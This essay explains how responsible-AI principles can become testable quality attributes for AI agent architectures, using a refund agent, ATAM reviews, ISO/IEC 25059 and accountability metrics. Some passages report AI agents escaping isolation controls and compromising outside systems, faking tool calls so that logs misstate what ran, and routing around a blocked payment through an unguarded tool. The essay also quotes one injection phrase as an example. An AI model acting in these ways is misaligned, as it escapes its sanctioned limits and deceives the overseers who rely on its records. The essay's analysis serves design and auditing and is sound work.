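# Using Responsible-AI Principles as Quality Attributes for Designing and Auditing AI Agent Architectures

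## Principles, quality attributes and agent architectures

Responsible-AI principles are broad requirements for AI systems and the people who run them. Most lists include accountability, transparency, safety, privacy and fairness. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2022) reports nearly one hundred published frameworks, with some consensus among them but very little that would help an engineer. For example, a principle of transparency does not specify what a developer should build or what an auditor should look for.

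Software architects have handled similarly broad demands for decades. Customers want systems that are secure, fast and easy to change, and architects restate each demand as a quality attribute. A quality attribute is a property of how well a system works, worded so that someone can check the system's architecture against it. The architecture consists of the system's components, how they connect, and the decisions behind them.

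The idea of applying quality attributes to AI predates today's agents. *Priority Quality Attributes for Engineering AI-enabled Systems* (2019), a position paper from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, listed five attributes expected to decide whether AI systems succeed in the public sector: security, privacy, data centricity (designing the software around how its data behave), sustainability (keeping the system sound as data and models change) and explainability. Its examples came from medical software. Many of the AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by then used "locked" algorithms, which give the same result each time for the same input, whereas agents may not.

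### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is a system in which a foundation model, usually a large language model, plans and takes actions through tools towards a goal that a person has set. The model itself only produces output such as text. The harness, the software around the model that runs the agent, turns that output into action. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) represent an agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, of model and harness. In their account, the model contributes language understanding, reasoning and proposals for action, while the harness determines what the model sees, carries out the actions, stores the task's state and handles failures.

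Researchers divide the harness in different ways. Guo and colleagues count six components, while *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists eight. *Towards Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) draws on 57 studies to present a reference architecture, a template for designing agents, that divides the harness even more finely. The components' functions matter more than their boundaries and are easiest to see by following one request.

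Suppose an online shop runs a refund agent, and a customer writes that her $340 coffee machine arrived broken and she wants her money back.

Her message first reaches a guardrail, a component that checks or limits what goes into, through or out of an agent. An input guardrail might remove her card number before the model sees it, or block a message meant as an attack. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the example of a user who tells the agent to ignore all its previous instructions and refund $1,000.

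In the next step, context and prompt handling, the harness assembles the text the model will read: the shop's standing instructions, the refund policy, descriptions of the available tools, and the message itself. It also draws on memory. Short-term memory is whatever fits into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can process at once. Long-term memory is stored outside the model, and the harness has to fetch anything relevant from it, such as two earlier claims by the same customer.

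The model then plans. It might split the goal into looking up the order, reading the policy on damaged goods, deciding, and paying. Workflow execution carries out the plan through tools, which are functions that read data or change something in the world. The model only outputs a request for a tool, such as the order lookup. The harness runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. *How the agent loop works*, from the documentation for Anthropic's agent toolkit, calls each round trip a turn. Turns continue until the model responds without requesting a tool. By default, there is no limit on their number or cost, but developers can limit both.

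Paying out $340 is riskier than looking up an order. OpenAI recommends rating each tool's risk by factors such as whether it can write data, whether its effects are reversible and how much money is at stake, then pausing the risky ones for a further check or a person's approval. It names large refunds as a case for human oversight, so the harness holds the payment until an employee approves it. If the employee refuses, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. An architect should worry about the model trying a different approach, because it may use a tool that nobody thought to guard, such as one that issues store credit.

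An output guardrail checks the reply to the customer, and the logs record the run. Lu and colleagues' reference architecture includes a "black box recorder" for this, which stores every component's input, output and intermediate data with a timestamp. An agent can issue refunds without such a recorder. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists an auditable record among the parts that some harnesses lack.

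Two of these controls are easy to confuse. The shop could write "never refund more than $200 without approval" into the agent's instructions, or it could program the harness to block the payment. Gertler and colleagues point out that an instruction is only more text for the model to read, so it influences behaviour but guarantees nothing. A block in the harness holds whatever the model outputs. They also distinguish permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking, from a sandbox, which sets the technical limits on what it can reach. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still delete files it had no authority to delete, and an approval rule cannot contain a process that has already escaped its sandbox. If a vendor reports only a single "security layer", the buyer cannot tell which of these two failures to expect.

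All this is a reason to examine the architecture as well as the model. Gertler and colleagues cite a coding benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 completed 2% of tasks in one harness and 12% in another. The harness can also affect safety results. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke through isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests and compromised some of the company's own research systems and some belonging to third parties. In preliminary experiments afterwards, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut the measured tendency to attack out-of-scope systems more than a hundredfold, compared with the research set-up. That figure comes from one evaluation and would be a poor guide to others. *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents* (Souza and Machado, 2026) finds that evaluators still concentrate on the model and overlook how planners,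 memory and tool routers shape what an agent does.

### Why "transparent" is not yet a requirement

InformIT's *Understanding Quality Attributes in Software Architecture*, an extract from a standard textbook, defines a quality attribute as a "measurable or testable property of a system" that indicates how well the system satisfies its stakeholders' needs. It separates quality requirements from functional requirements, which state what the system must do, and from constraints, which are design decisions already made. For a shop's customer service agent, issuing refunds is a functional requirement, and a contract that ties the shop to one model supplier is a constraint. Quality requirements cover how often the agent pays the wrong amount and how long it takes to find out why.

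Quality requirements give the architect a reason to prefer one design over another. *Understanding Quality Attributes*, a set of teaching slides by Bass, Clements and Kazman, notes that an unlimited number of architectures could deliver a given set of functions. For example, ten quite different designs could all issue refunds.

The requirement "the system shall be transparent" does not specify whether the system must be transparent to the customer, the support desk or an outside auditor. It also does not specify what must be disclosed, which might be that an AI system handled the claim or why it refused it. Nor does it set how quickly an explanation must come or how long it must remain available. Two engineers could study the same agent, disagree about whether it complies, and have no observation that would settle the matter. Bass and colleagues likewise call "modifiable" meaningless as a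 requirement. They also complain that people waste endless time arguing over which quality a concern belongs to, a problem that also arises when trying to separate transparency from accountability.

They address both problems with a scenario, a six-part description of an event and how the system should respond. Here is one for the refund agent, with invented figures.

| Part | What it specifies | Refund agent |
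|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what causes the event | A customer whose claim the agent refused |
| Stimulus | The event itself | She asks the shop why |
| Environment | The conditions at the time | Normal operation, up to 90 days after the refusal, with a newer model now in service |
| Artefact | The part of the system that the event affects | The agent's logs and the search tool that staff use on them |
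| Response | What should happen | A support worker who did not build the agent finds the step that led to the refusal and the policy text then in the model's context |
| Response measure | How to tell whether the response was good enough | In at least 95 of 100 refusals picked at random, the worker finds both within ten minutes, and a developer confirms the answer |

The shop can now run a trial that the agent will either pass or fail. A real team would have to argue for the 95 and the ten minutes, and that argument is useful because it makes people say how much transparency is worth the effort and expense. In their 2022 roadmap, Lu and colleagues similarly urged developers to make ethical requirements measurable where sensible and to avoid vague ones that nobody can verify.

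The refund scenario leaves out disclosure, though, which the roadmap includes in its summary of the transparency principle so that people know when an AI system is dealing with them or affecting them. The agent could pass the scenario while every customer believed that a human had read her claim. A second scenario could cover disclosure, but only if somebody noticed the gap. This is partly why there are catalogues of general scenarios, which are written for any system of a given kind and then adapted into concrete scenarios for a particular system. *AgentArcEval* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) supplies one for agents.

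### Reviewing an architecture with ATAM

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM), which the Software Engineering Institute developed in the late 1990s, also uses scenarios to review an architecture, and can be used before the system is built. Bass, Clements and Kazman describe the process in *Evaluating an Architecture*. Three to five outside evaluators meet the project's decision makers and architect, and later a wider group of stakeholders such as users, testers and maintainers. A decision maker presents the business goals. The architect presents the design and its architectural approaches, which are the recognised solutions it relies on, such as keeping a spare copy of a component in case the first one fails. The participants write scenarios and rank them. The architect then explains how the design would respond to each high-ranking scenario, while the evaluators ask probing questions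 and take notes.

The refund agent can illustrate the few terms used in the notes. Its approach to safety is to require human approval for payments above a threshold, say $200.

- The threshold is a sensitivity point, a decision with a marked effect on some quality attribute: raise it, and more wrong refunds go out.
- It is also a trade-off point, a decision that improves one attribute and worsens another. Lowering it stops more wrong refunds and makes more customers wait for an employee.
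- A risk is a decision that may have undesirable consequences. If the harness compares each payment with the threshold separately, nothing stops ten refunds of $190 to the same person.
- A non-risk is a decision that the evaluators have analysed and judged safe, perhaps the choice to give the order-lookup tool no power to change orders.

ATAM was designed to expose risks rather than produce precise measurements, and at the design stage there is often nothing to measure. In an early evaluation of a US Army battlefield system, rough figures were enough. Soldiers' computers reported to a commander's computer over a slow, shared radio link, and one backup could take over from the commander's computer. More backups would have made the system harder to knock out, but each would have added traffic to the link. Simple arithmetic on message sizes revealed that the number of backups was a trade-off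 point between availability and performance. The contractor had brought no scenarios about either attribute to the first meeting.

An ATAM review supports similarly limited conclusions about a principle. Its finding that a logging design looks safe is a judgement by experienced people, and does not establish that support staff will find the reason for a refusal in 95 cases out of 100.

The time a full review takes also limits its use. Evaluators spend 20 to 30 person-days on it, and the architect and stakeholders must contribute time too, though Bass and colleagues also offer a lightweight version that takes half a day. According to Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, many organisations skip formal evaluation for this reason. They built a team of AI agents that play the customer, manager, architect and evaluators, and that draft a report in under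 five minutes for less than 50 cents. The drafts scored 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness. But the agents worked from tidy summaries that the researchers had extracted from published case studies, and few real projects have documents that good. Human stakeholders usually think of important scenarios that the architect had not considered, and it is unclear whether a simulated customer would do the same for an undocumented system.

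### From principle to evidence

Together, these tools form a chain from principle to attribute, scenario, design decision and evidence. For the refund agent, the principle is transparency and the attribute is observability, which is how far people can see what an agent is doing from the records and signals it produces. The scenario is the one in the table. The design decision might be to record every prompt, retrieved document, tool call and approval, along with the model's version, in a log that the agent cannot alter. The evidence is anything that shows the decision took effect and the response measure holds.

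Turning a principle into a check can go wrong at each step. In this example, the step from transparency to observability already replaced the customer's understanding with the support desk's. A log detailed enough to explain a refusal also stores personal data, so the decision to keep one is a trade-off point between observability and privacy. The last step depends a good deal on where the evidence comes from.

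A design document shows what the architects intended. It is available early, when changes are easy to make, and it may be the only place where anyone wrote down the reasons for a decision. But it goes out of date, and a specification that requires a tamper-proof log is no evidence that the log exists.

Source code is better evidence, because a reviewer can check whether the payment tool has an approval step before it and whether every route to a refund writes to the log. Bass and colleagues advise reviewers to note where the code implements each design decision, partly to help later audits. But the code doesn't show how the model behaves or which settings were on. The toolkit that Anthropic documents, for example, has several permission modes, and an action that needs a person's approval in one mode runs automatically in another.

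The remaining source of evidence is the running system, with its logs, traces and test results. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's research agent, which sends several subordinate agents to search in parallel. Users reported that it missed information that was easy to find. The developers could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, badly chosen sources or failing tools until they added tracing, which records each run step by step. Such evidence exists only for runs made after someone has designed the system to collect it.

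Logs can also be false. An independent investigation of OpenAI's July 2026 incident, which Gertler and colleagues cite, found that agents had shared techniques for faking tool calls, so that the recorded command differed from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained such fakes, all of them small in scale. Gertler and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to compare what a developer declared, what the system logged and what someone observed independently. They also want a record of each run's starting configuration, material changes and final state, because an agent's tools and permissions can change between releases and even during a task. For the refund agent, the independent observation can be the bank's list of payments from the shop's account, which an auditor can compare with the agent's log.

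## Which principles can be treated as software qualities

A shop can check part of its refund agent's transparency with a pass-or-fail test. Other principles are harder to test this way, and researchers and standards bodies disagree about which ones.

### Sorting Australia's eight principles

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, judged that five of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles resemble software qualities and that the other three are matters of governance. They considered the eight principles broadly similar to the many other lists around the world.

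| Principle | What it requires | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | The system benefits individuals, society and the environment | Software quality |
| Human-centred values | It respects human rights, diversity and people's autonomy | Software quality |
| Fairness | It is inclusive and accessible, and does not discriminate unfairly | Software quality |
| Privacy protection and security | It upholds privacy rights and keeps data secure | Software quality |
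| Reliability and safety | It reliably does what its makers intended | Software quality |
| Transparency and explainability | People know when an AI system significantly affects them, and can find out when they are dealing with one | Governance |
| Contestability | People can challenge the system's use or output through a timely process | Governance |
| Accountability | Those responsible for each phase of the system's life are identifiable and answer for outcomes, and humans can oversee the system | Governance |

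They group the five principles together because engineers can handle and check them much like other quality attributes. Researchers in dependable computing have long studied reliability, safety and security, so architects can specify these as requirements at the start and choose design patterns known to help. They can even quantify reliability. Privacy was not a standard software quality, but laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation have pushed engineers to treat it as one and develop privacy patterns. For fairness, developers have collected methods for removing bias at different stages, from the training data to the finished predictions.

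The governance principles serve largely to raise people's confidence in the system. Each requires a specific function, which may come from the software or from the organisation behind it. Contestability, the ability of affected people to challenge an output and have it reviewed, needs both. The refund agent's software can provide an appeal button, but only the shop can assign an employee with the time to read the appeal and the authority to overturn a refusal.

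The chapter classifies the principles inconsistently. Zhu and colleagues first count wellbeing and human-centred values as software qualities, but when they turn to requirements, they treat both as functional requirements. They also admit that it is hard to establish whether a system fulfils these two adequately. The later classification is more convincing, at least about this difficulty, because people would dispute any response measure for "benefits society" and no test could settle the dispute.

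A principle classed as a governance matter can still be tested. The shop could require that in 95 of 100 appeals, an employee who had no part in the refusal reaches a decision within five working days. This requirement fits the six-part scenario format, but the artefact includes a staff rota and a delegation of authority, which a reviewer won't find by reading only the agent's code.

### Trust and trustworthiness

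Zhu and colleagues also criticize earlier work for confusing trustworthiness, which is how the system actually behaves, with trust, which is someone's opinion of that behavior. They borrow a definition of trust as a person's current subjective estimate of the probability that the system will later behave as that person prefers.

Here *p* is the real probability of the preferred behaviour, and *p̂* is the person's estimate of it. Suppose the refund agent decides 97% of claims correctly, so *p* is 0.97, but a customer who has had bad experiences with chatbots has a *p̂* of 0.6. She demands a human, and the shop pays for a review that she probably did not need. Now suppose *p* is 0.8 and a busy employee's *p̂* is 0.99. He approves whatever the agent proposes, and one claim in five goes wrong. In everyday speech, people either trust something or they don't. Zhu and colleagues account for this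 with a threshold, so that a person relies on the system once *p̂* is high enough.

Because the definition uses the word "preferred", an agent's trustworthiness depends on whose preferences are considered. The shop prefers correct decisions and the customer prefers her money back, so the same agent can be more trustworthy to one than to the other.

A person's grasp of numbers, earlier experiences, and how much of the system's behaviour they see can all make *p̂* differ from *p*. Research that Zhu and colleagues cite suggests that a system's features play only a minor part in people's trust in it, and that regulation, worries about jobs and general familiarity with AI also influence trust.

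The paper's example is a project to predict crop yields from satellite images and farm data. The team used federated learning, which keeps each farm's data on a local server and sends only model updates to a central server. This gave strong privacy protection, but the team found the method and its guarantees difficult to explain to farmers. The farmers accepted the system anyway, because they trusted the team and understood that their data never left the local server. The team also checked the data and the model for hidden bias. It did not explicitly explain these issues to the farmers, but it trained and explained the model using attributes they understood, so that they could have more trust in its fairness across groups. These are the team's own retrospective observations, so they illustrate the distinction but do not test it.

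Quality attributes should describe an agent's trustworthiness rather than people's trust in it. A survey in which 90% of customers call the refund agent fair measures their trust, *p̂*, so an auditor who files it as evidence of fairness has recorded the wrong quantity. Trust still matters to a designer because employees who trust an agent too much will stop checking it.

### Products and processes

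An organisation can pursue a principle through the product (its code, data, model and design) or through the process of building and running it. Zhu and colleagues list mechanisms of both kinds for all eight principles. For transparency, one product mechanism is a "Why did you do that?" button, while process mechanisms include letting outsiders inspect the work throughout development and considering whether an algorithm should make the decision at all. For fairness, product mechanisms include training data and algorithms designed to limit bias, and process mechanisms include an agreed way to settle conflicts between fairness and accuracy, an ethics board and licences for developers.

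They advise relying more on product mechanisms where people can define and quantify a principle, and more on process mechanisms where they cannot. They argue that nobody can write down every goal, side effect and constraint for any AI system that works out its own way of solving a problem, so no check on the product can cover everything that matters. This applies fairly strongly to agents. For example, the team that guarded the refund tool may not have considered that the agent could issue store credit instead.

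### What ISO/IEC 25059 adds

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish a family of standards on software quality. The central standard, ISO/IEC 25010 (2023), defines a product quality model with nine characteristics, such as reliability and security, which branch into sub-characteristics. The 2023 edition added safety and renamed usability "interaction capability". A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25019, covers quality in use, which concerns a product's effects on people in a real setting.

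ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) extends the model to AI systems. The table lists its additions, all of which remain in the draft second edition, ISO/IEC DIS 25059 (2025). The meanings and positions given follow that draft.

| Addition | Where it sits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Functional adaptability | Product quality, under functional suitability | How accurately the system learns from data or its own past actions and uses this in later predictions |
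| User controllability | Product quality, under interaction capability | How far a user can intervene appropriately and in time |
| Transparency | Product quality, under interaction capability, and again in quality in use | How far appropriate information about the system reaches the relevant stakeholders |
| Robustness | Product quality, under reliability | How far the system stays functionally correct "under any circumstances" |
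| Intervenability | Product quality, under security | How far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Quality in use | How far the product reduces potential societal or ethical risks |

Most of these are still only names for concerns, so an architect could not test a design against them as written. "Appropriate information" and "relevant stakeholders" do not specify who must learn what, and "the system shall be transparent" has the same problem. No finite set of tests can cover "any circumstances". A team would have to write scenarios for each entry. The draft's note on functional correctness, that AI systems do not usually give correct results in every situation, is realistic.

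The standard nearly reverses the Australian sorting. Its product model has entries for transparency and accountability, which Zhu and colleagues count as governance, but none for fairness or privacy, which they count as software qualities. Security does have an entry. Fairness and privacy appear instead in a note to societal and ethical risk mitigation, in a list of about ten concerns that also includes the rule of law and labour practices. This range is so broad that it hardly works as a single attribute, since a design decision could easily improve one concern and damage another.

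Contestability appears in neither the product model nor the note. User controllability and intervenability are the closest qualities, but both involve stepping in while the system is running. The customer with the broken coffee machine needs a way to contest the refusal afterward.

The second edition was still unpublished by September 2026, when arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page from a project that publishes reference material for software architects, described it as a final draft. ISO and IEC had put the draft to a vote from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, and their catalogue entry in June 2026 showed the project at the close of that vote. A standards catalogue gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date for the European version. The 2023 edition, which European standards bodies adopted unchanged in August 2024, remains current until a new edition appears.

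The draft makes modest changes. It adopts the new names in ISO/IEC 25010, puts environmental sustainability under performance efficiency, and adds a separate model for the quality of AI services. The service model includes "traceability", but defines it as the degree to which outcomes can be traced to or from users' needs, so it would not help an auditor find out who approved a payment.

Evaluators can also use ISO/IEC TS 25058, a 2024 document on assessing AI systems against the model. ISO/IEC has approved work on a replacement that will contain quality measures as well as guidance.

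### What happens to accountability

ISO/IEC 25010 places accountability under security, beside confidentiality and integrity. arc42 quotes the 2023 definition as the "capability of a product to enable actions of an entity to be traced uniquely ...", where an entity could be a user or a program. Under the Australian principle, the people responsible for each phase of an AI system's life should be "identifiable and accountable for the outcomes of the AI systems", with human oversight in place.

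Suppose the refund agent makes the ten $190 refunds that fall below its approval threshold, and all ten claims turn out to be fraudulent. The log records every payment under the agent's own account, so each action can be traced uniquely to an entity and the shop meets the ISO definition of accountability. But the agent is software, so it can't repay the shop or be disciplined.

The definition also covers actions, whereas the principle covers outcomes. No single payment broke a rule, and the loss came from all ten together. Somebody set the threshold at $200 and somebody decided that the harness should compare each payment with it separately, perhaps months before the first claim arrived. A log of the agent's actions starts too late to show who made these decisions. Even if it did, the definition doesn't require those people to answer to anyone. It also leaves out human oversight, since an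 agent can be fully traceable when nobody has the means to stop it.

The standard's definition suits the setting that security engineers usually have in mind. When a bank clerk logs in and alters an account, tracing the change to the login nearly amounts to tracing it to the clerk, who is then responsible under the bank's own rules. One of the security definitions that arc42 lists beside the ISO one includes this further step, with activities traced to "individuals who may then be held responsible for their actions". An agent's login belongs to software, so the shop needs a separate record of who deployed the agent and who set its permissions. The shop could build this into the design by refusing to start a run unless the log includes the name of an employee who has accepted responsibility for the agent's current settings.

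The crop project shows that traceability does not guarantee accountability. Zhu and colleagues report that the team kept the history of its code, models and data but never assigned accountability to particular roles. Instead, a legal agreement between the farmers and the team mostly covered accountability. Zhu and colleagues also distinguish responsibility, the duty to complete a task, from accountability, the duty to answer for it afterwards. For example, a developer may be responsible for an algorithm while the chief executive is accountable for its biased decisions, and a commit log would identify only the developer.

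The demand shrinks again when it becomes a number. ISO/IEC DIS 25023 (2026), the draft of a companion standard on measuring product quality, offers three measures of accountability. The main one is the completeness of the audit trail:

*X* = *A* / *B*

*A* is the number of user accesses or activities that the logs record, and *B* is the number they must record. If the shop requires a log entry for each of 2,000 payments and finds 1,980, *X* is 0.99. The other two measures are the share of log types that the product keeps for the required period and the share of required log-storage safeguards that it includes, such as a warning to an administrator when space runs low.

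None of the three checks whether the entries identify the right entity. Twenty agents that share one account could score 1 and still fail the definition that the score is supposed to represent. Whoever writes the requirements also chooses *B*, so a team that requires very little logging can easily score 1. The draft reasonably sets no pass mark, because acceptable values depend on the product and its users.

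These measures are still useful, because an investigator with no log will struggle to hold anyone to account, and *X* is easy to calculate. But they become misleading when a vendor reports them as "accountability" to a buyer who expects the Australian meaning. Later researchers have divided accountability into three facets and looked for metrics for each.

### Lists for agents

Papers on agents have also proposed lists of qualities, for different purposes. *AgentSLA* (Jouneaux and Cabot, 2025) is meant to help people write service level agreements, which are contracts that set a minimum quality in numbers. In its example, the first piece of a reply must arrive in less than a second, averaged over the last ten messages. The paper extends ISO/IEC 25010 directly and doesn't refer to ISO/IEC 25059, which was published two years earlier.

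*Analysis of Architecture Options for Foundation-Model-Based Agents* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2024, since revised) reviews 66 studies from a literature search up to July 2025 and identifies 74 design options and nine qualities. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) proposes five dimensions of trustworthiness for agents in power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. Each pairs two related concerns: safety with respect for constraints, robustness with reliability, transparency with interpretability, accountability with auditability, and privacy with security.

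Microsoft's guidance, *Responsible AI for agent design*, applies the company's six principles to agents in its Copilot office software. *Design principles*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives five principles for architects who build agents.

| List | Accountability | Fairness | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jouneaux and Cabot | Under security, with a wider definition | Part of reliability | A quality, under interaction capability |
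| Zhou and colleagues | Part of the description of "Responsible & Trustworthy AI", with no entry of its own | Under "Responsible & Trustworthy AI" | A result of other design choices |
| Al-Refai and colleagues | A dimension, paired with auditability | Not a dimension | Not a dimension |
| Microsoft | A duty of the teams that develop agents | A principle | A design choice that the principles inform |
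| AWS | Not named | Not named | A level to define in advance, with oversight to match |

The lists differ on whether accountability has to involve a person. Jouneaux and Cabot extend the ISO definition to cover tracing an entity's actions through the AI model. This could help connect a customer's message with the payment that followed, but it still covers only tracing. Al-Refai and colleagues want investigators to be able to reconstruct decisions and failures and assign them to "responsible actors or system components". The phrase "or system components" allows the organisation to avoid responsibility, because a review could conclude that the memory module was to blame. Their fuller list of requirements is better because it includes human override and clear boundaries of responsibility.

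Microsoft holds the teams that develop agents responsible for ensuring that the system follows the principles and operates under human governance. But according to the same guidance, designers do not configure the safety filters, which Microsoft enforces for the whole platform. A team is therefore responsible for an agent whose behaviour depends partly on a component it can't adjust, and a review of that team's architecture would need to record the limits of its control.

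Fairness is even less settled as a software quality. Al-Refai and colleagues leave it out of their five dimensions, perhaps because their interest is in machinery, but an agent that decides which neighbourhoods lose power first during a shortage still has a fairness problem. Jouneaux and Cabot include fairness, with metrics for the share of tests for racist, sexist and similar bias that an agent passes. The refund agent could pass every such test and still refuse more claims from poorer postcodes. An architect who used only the AWS page would find good advice on tracing every action and reviewing prompts as carefully as code, but nothing about checking refusal rates.

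The dispute over autonomy is partly about what a quality attribute is. Jouneaux and Cabot say that an agent's level of autonomy depends on how often it needs new information from the user, and that this level can improve or worsen the quality of the interaction. Zhou and colleagues argue that autonomy emerges from choices about planning, coordination and learning, and is not itself a quality. On their view, an architect should judge autonomy by its effects on qualities such as reliability and maintainability. This position makes more sense for a design review, because reviewers can't tell whether a refund agent that asks fewer questions is better until they know how many wrong refunds it makes. A contract could still limit autonomy, provided the parties had agreed why they wanted the limit. AWS takes a similarly practical approach, in which human review deepens as the consequences of an action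 grow.

Even where the lists share a word, the intended audience may differ. For Microsoft, transparency includes telling users that AI-generated content may be incorrect. Al-Refai and colleagues use the word to mean that a reviewer can trace the agent's goals, tool calls and changes to its memory. An agent could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

Zhou and colleagues group transparency, explainability, observability, fairness and privacy under responsible AI, and give each design option a single rating for the group, from strongly negative to strongly positive. They rate memory stored as ordinary text strongly positive because people can read it. But readable notes on customers are also a privacy risk, and the single rating hides this trade-off, which an architect needs to see. Twelve experts gave the classification 4.63 out of 5 for completeness, though the survey did not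 check each rating separately.

In an example from the same study, the architect of an agent that audits company accounts prioritizes reliability and auditability, which means producing and keeping enough trustworthy evidence for an audit to reach a verdict. Auditability is not one of the nine qualities, so the architect chooses between planning along one path and planning along several based on their maintainability ratings, on the argument that parallel paths are hard to debug or reproduce. Maintainability is a sensible substitute but doesn't guarantee auditability, because a system that is easy to maintain may still keep no records.

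Al-Refai and colleagues offer some support for treating these attributes separately. They rated nine classes of agent architecture on their five dimensions. Agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls scored high on transparency, because they leave a readable trace, but low on accountability. Designs that separate the model's reasoning from the permission to act scored high on accountability but only medium on transparency. The ratings are the researchers' judgements from the literature, so the pattern is suggestive at best. It does fit the refund agent, which can have a complete log even if nobody at the shop has agreed to take responsibility for what the agent does.

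No list is generally accepted, and the evaluation method AgentArcEval uses another, with eleven attributes. A claim that an agent "meets responsible-AI requirements" therefore means little until the vendor names the list and gives its definitions. The refund agent could, with the same logs, satisfy ISO/IEC's definition of accountability but not Microsoft's.

### Can principles do the job at all?

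The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt raised a more basic objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). Medicine also works from broad ethical principles, but doctors have institutions that give those principles force, and AI developers mostly don't. Zhu and colleagues list the same things as missing: professional norms, legal and professional accountability, clear common aims, fiduciary duties (legal duties to put another person's interests first) and proven methods for translating principles into practice. For example, a doctor owes a duty to the patient, but an engineer who builds a refund agent works for the shop, not for the customer whose claim the agent refuses.

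If Mittelstadt is right, quality attributes can solve only part of the problem. Scenarios and standards address the lack of methods for translating principles into practice, but they don't give engineers a duty to customers or settle what should happen to a company whose agent fails a scenario.

Zhu and colleagues accept much of this and add another cause. They think researchers have focused too narrowly on proving things about the product, often with mathematical guarantees that exist for only a few properties, such as privacy and fairness. They suggest process mechanisms that could fill some of the gap: ethics boards, training, incentives for employees who spot ethical risks, reviews that include representatives of the people affected, and certificates for an organisation's ethical maturity. These can build norms where a profession has none and address principles that nobody knows how to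 quantify.

The reply is reasonable but partial. The chapter acknowledges that no mechanism can guarantee a good outcome alone, and that many depend on regulators and on work across whole industries. The reply also has little evidence behind it, and a process can be followed without changing anything, as when an ethics board meets every month to no effect. In the crop project, the process mechanism for fairness was to have two team members build models in parallel, but the chapter does not report whether this made the predictions any fairer.

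An auditor can at least check whether a process can change what the agent does. For example, the shop might have a named manager who reads a sample of refusals each week and has the authority to lower the payment threshold or switch the agent off. The auditor can ask for her notes and look for a week in which the settings changed because of them. Whether the customer can make the shop pay for a wrongful refusal is still a legal question.

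## Breaking accountability into metrics

Accountability in the Australian sense requires people to answer for outcomes, which neither the ISO definition nor a score for log completeness covers. In *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), mainly from Data61 at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tried to break this fuller idea into checks that an organisation can pass or fail. They found that the existing AI metrics collections from the OECD and NIST, the US standards institute, concentrated on models and had nothing on accountability.

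They start from answerability, which means that an accountable person must justify their actions to an authority that can impose consequences. They divide accountability into three facets. Responsibility establishes who is accountable to whom. Auditability establishes what they are accountable for, with evidence that makes their actions traceable and defensible. Redressability provides a remedy or compensation when those actions cause harm. If the refund agent wrongly refuses a claim, responsibility means the shop can name the manager who approved the refund policy, auditability means it can show which policy text and model version led to the refusal, and redressability means the customer gets her $340.

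The catalogue has three kinds of metric, adapted from a textbook on software measurement. A process metric checks how an organisation works, such as whether it investigates incidents. A product metric checks what that work produces, such as an incident report or a feature of the system. A resource metric covers the tools, guidelines and laws that support the work. The term "metric" fits this last kind only loosely. For example, the catalogue lists the EU AI Act as a resource metric, although the law doesn't measure anything about a particular company.

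### The eleven process metrics

In September 2023, Xia and colleagues searched five databases for titles that combined AI with accountability and found 221 results. They added 33 papers from a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and kept 40 academic studies in total. They also selected seven sources from outside academic publishing, such as government frameworks and company guidance, and followed references until they had 24. One researcher sorted the practices in all these sources under the three facets, and three others reviewed the result. This produced eleven process metrics.

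The method collects people's recommendations but cannot show that following them makes a company more accountable. The researchers were still testing the metrics with users when they published.

The first three columns of the table follow the catalogue. The last column is a judgement of how much a reviewer could learn from the refund agent's design documents and code alone.

| Facet | Process metric | Evidence | Visible in the architecture? |
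|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Roles and responsibilities | Procedure manuals, contracts, position descriptions | No |
| Responsibility | Governance committee | Policy document on the committee | No |
| Responsibility | Organisational risk tolerance | Policy document on tolerance and mitigations | Partly |
| Responsibility | Training in responsible AI | Training certificates | No |
| Responsibility | Assessment of staff and organisational capability | Assessment reports | No |
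| Auditability | Data provenance | Records of data sources and versions | Partly |
| Auditability | Model provenance | Records of model choice, limits and versions | Partly |
| Auditability | System provenance and logging | System records, logs, version control | Mostly |
| Auditability | Auditing | Audit reports, certificates, licences | No |
| Redressability | Incident reporting and response | Incident records, a feature for user reports | Partly |
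| Redressability | Built-in redundancy | Spare components or functions | Mostly |

The catalogue lists topics and considerations, not questions. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera et al., 2024), from largely the same team, turns AI ethics principles into questions. *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG* (Alphinity and CSIRO, 2024), a framework for investors, draws on both the question bank and the catalogue.

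On roles and responsibilities, investors ask whether the company has a framework that clearly defines who does what with AI. Xia and colleagues want defined roles for design, deployment, procurement and compliance, and an agreement about liability when a company buys AI as a service. The refund shop could prove its answer with the position description of the manager who owns the agent and the contract with its model supplier. As a metric, Alphinity and CSIRO suggest the percentage of AI roles that the company has defined. The shop could score 100% even if it assigned every role to one junior developer with no authority to change anything.

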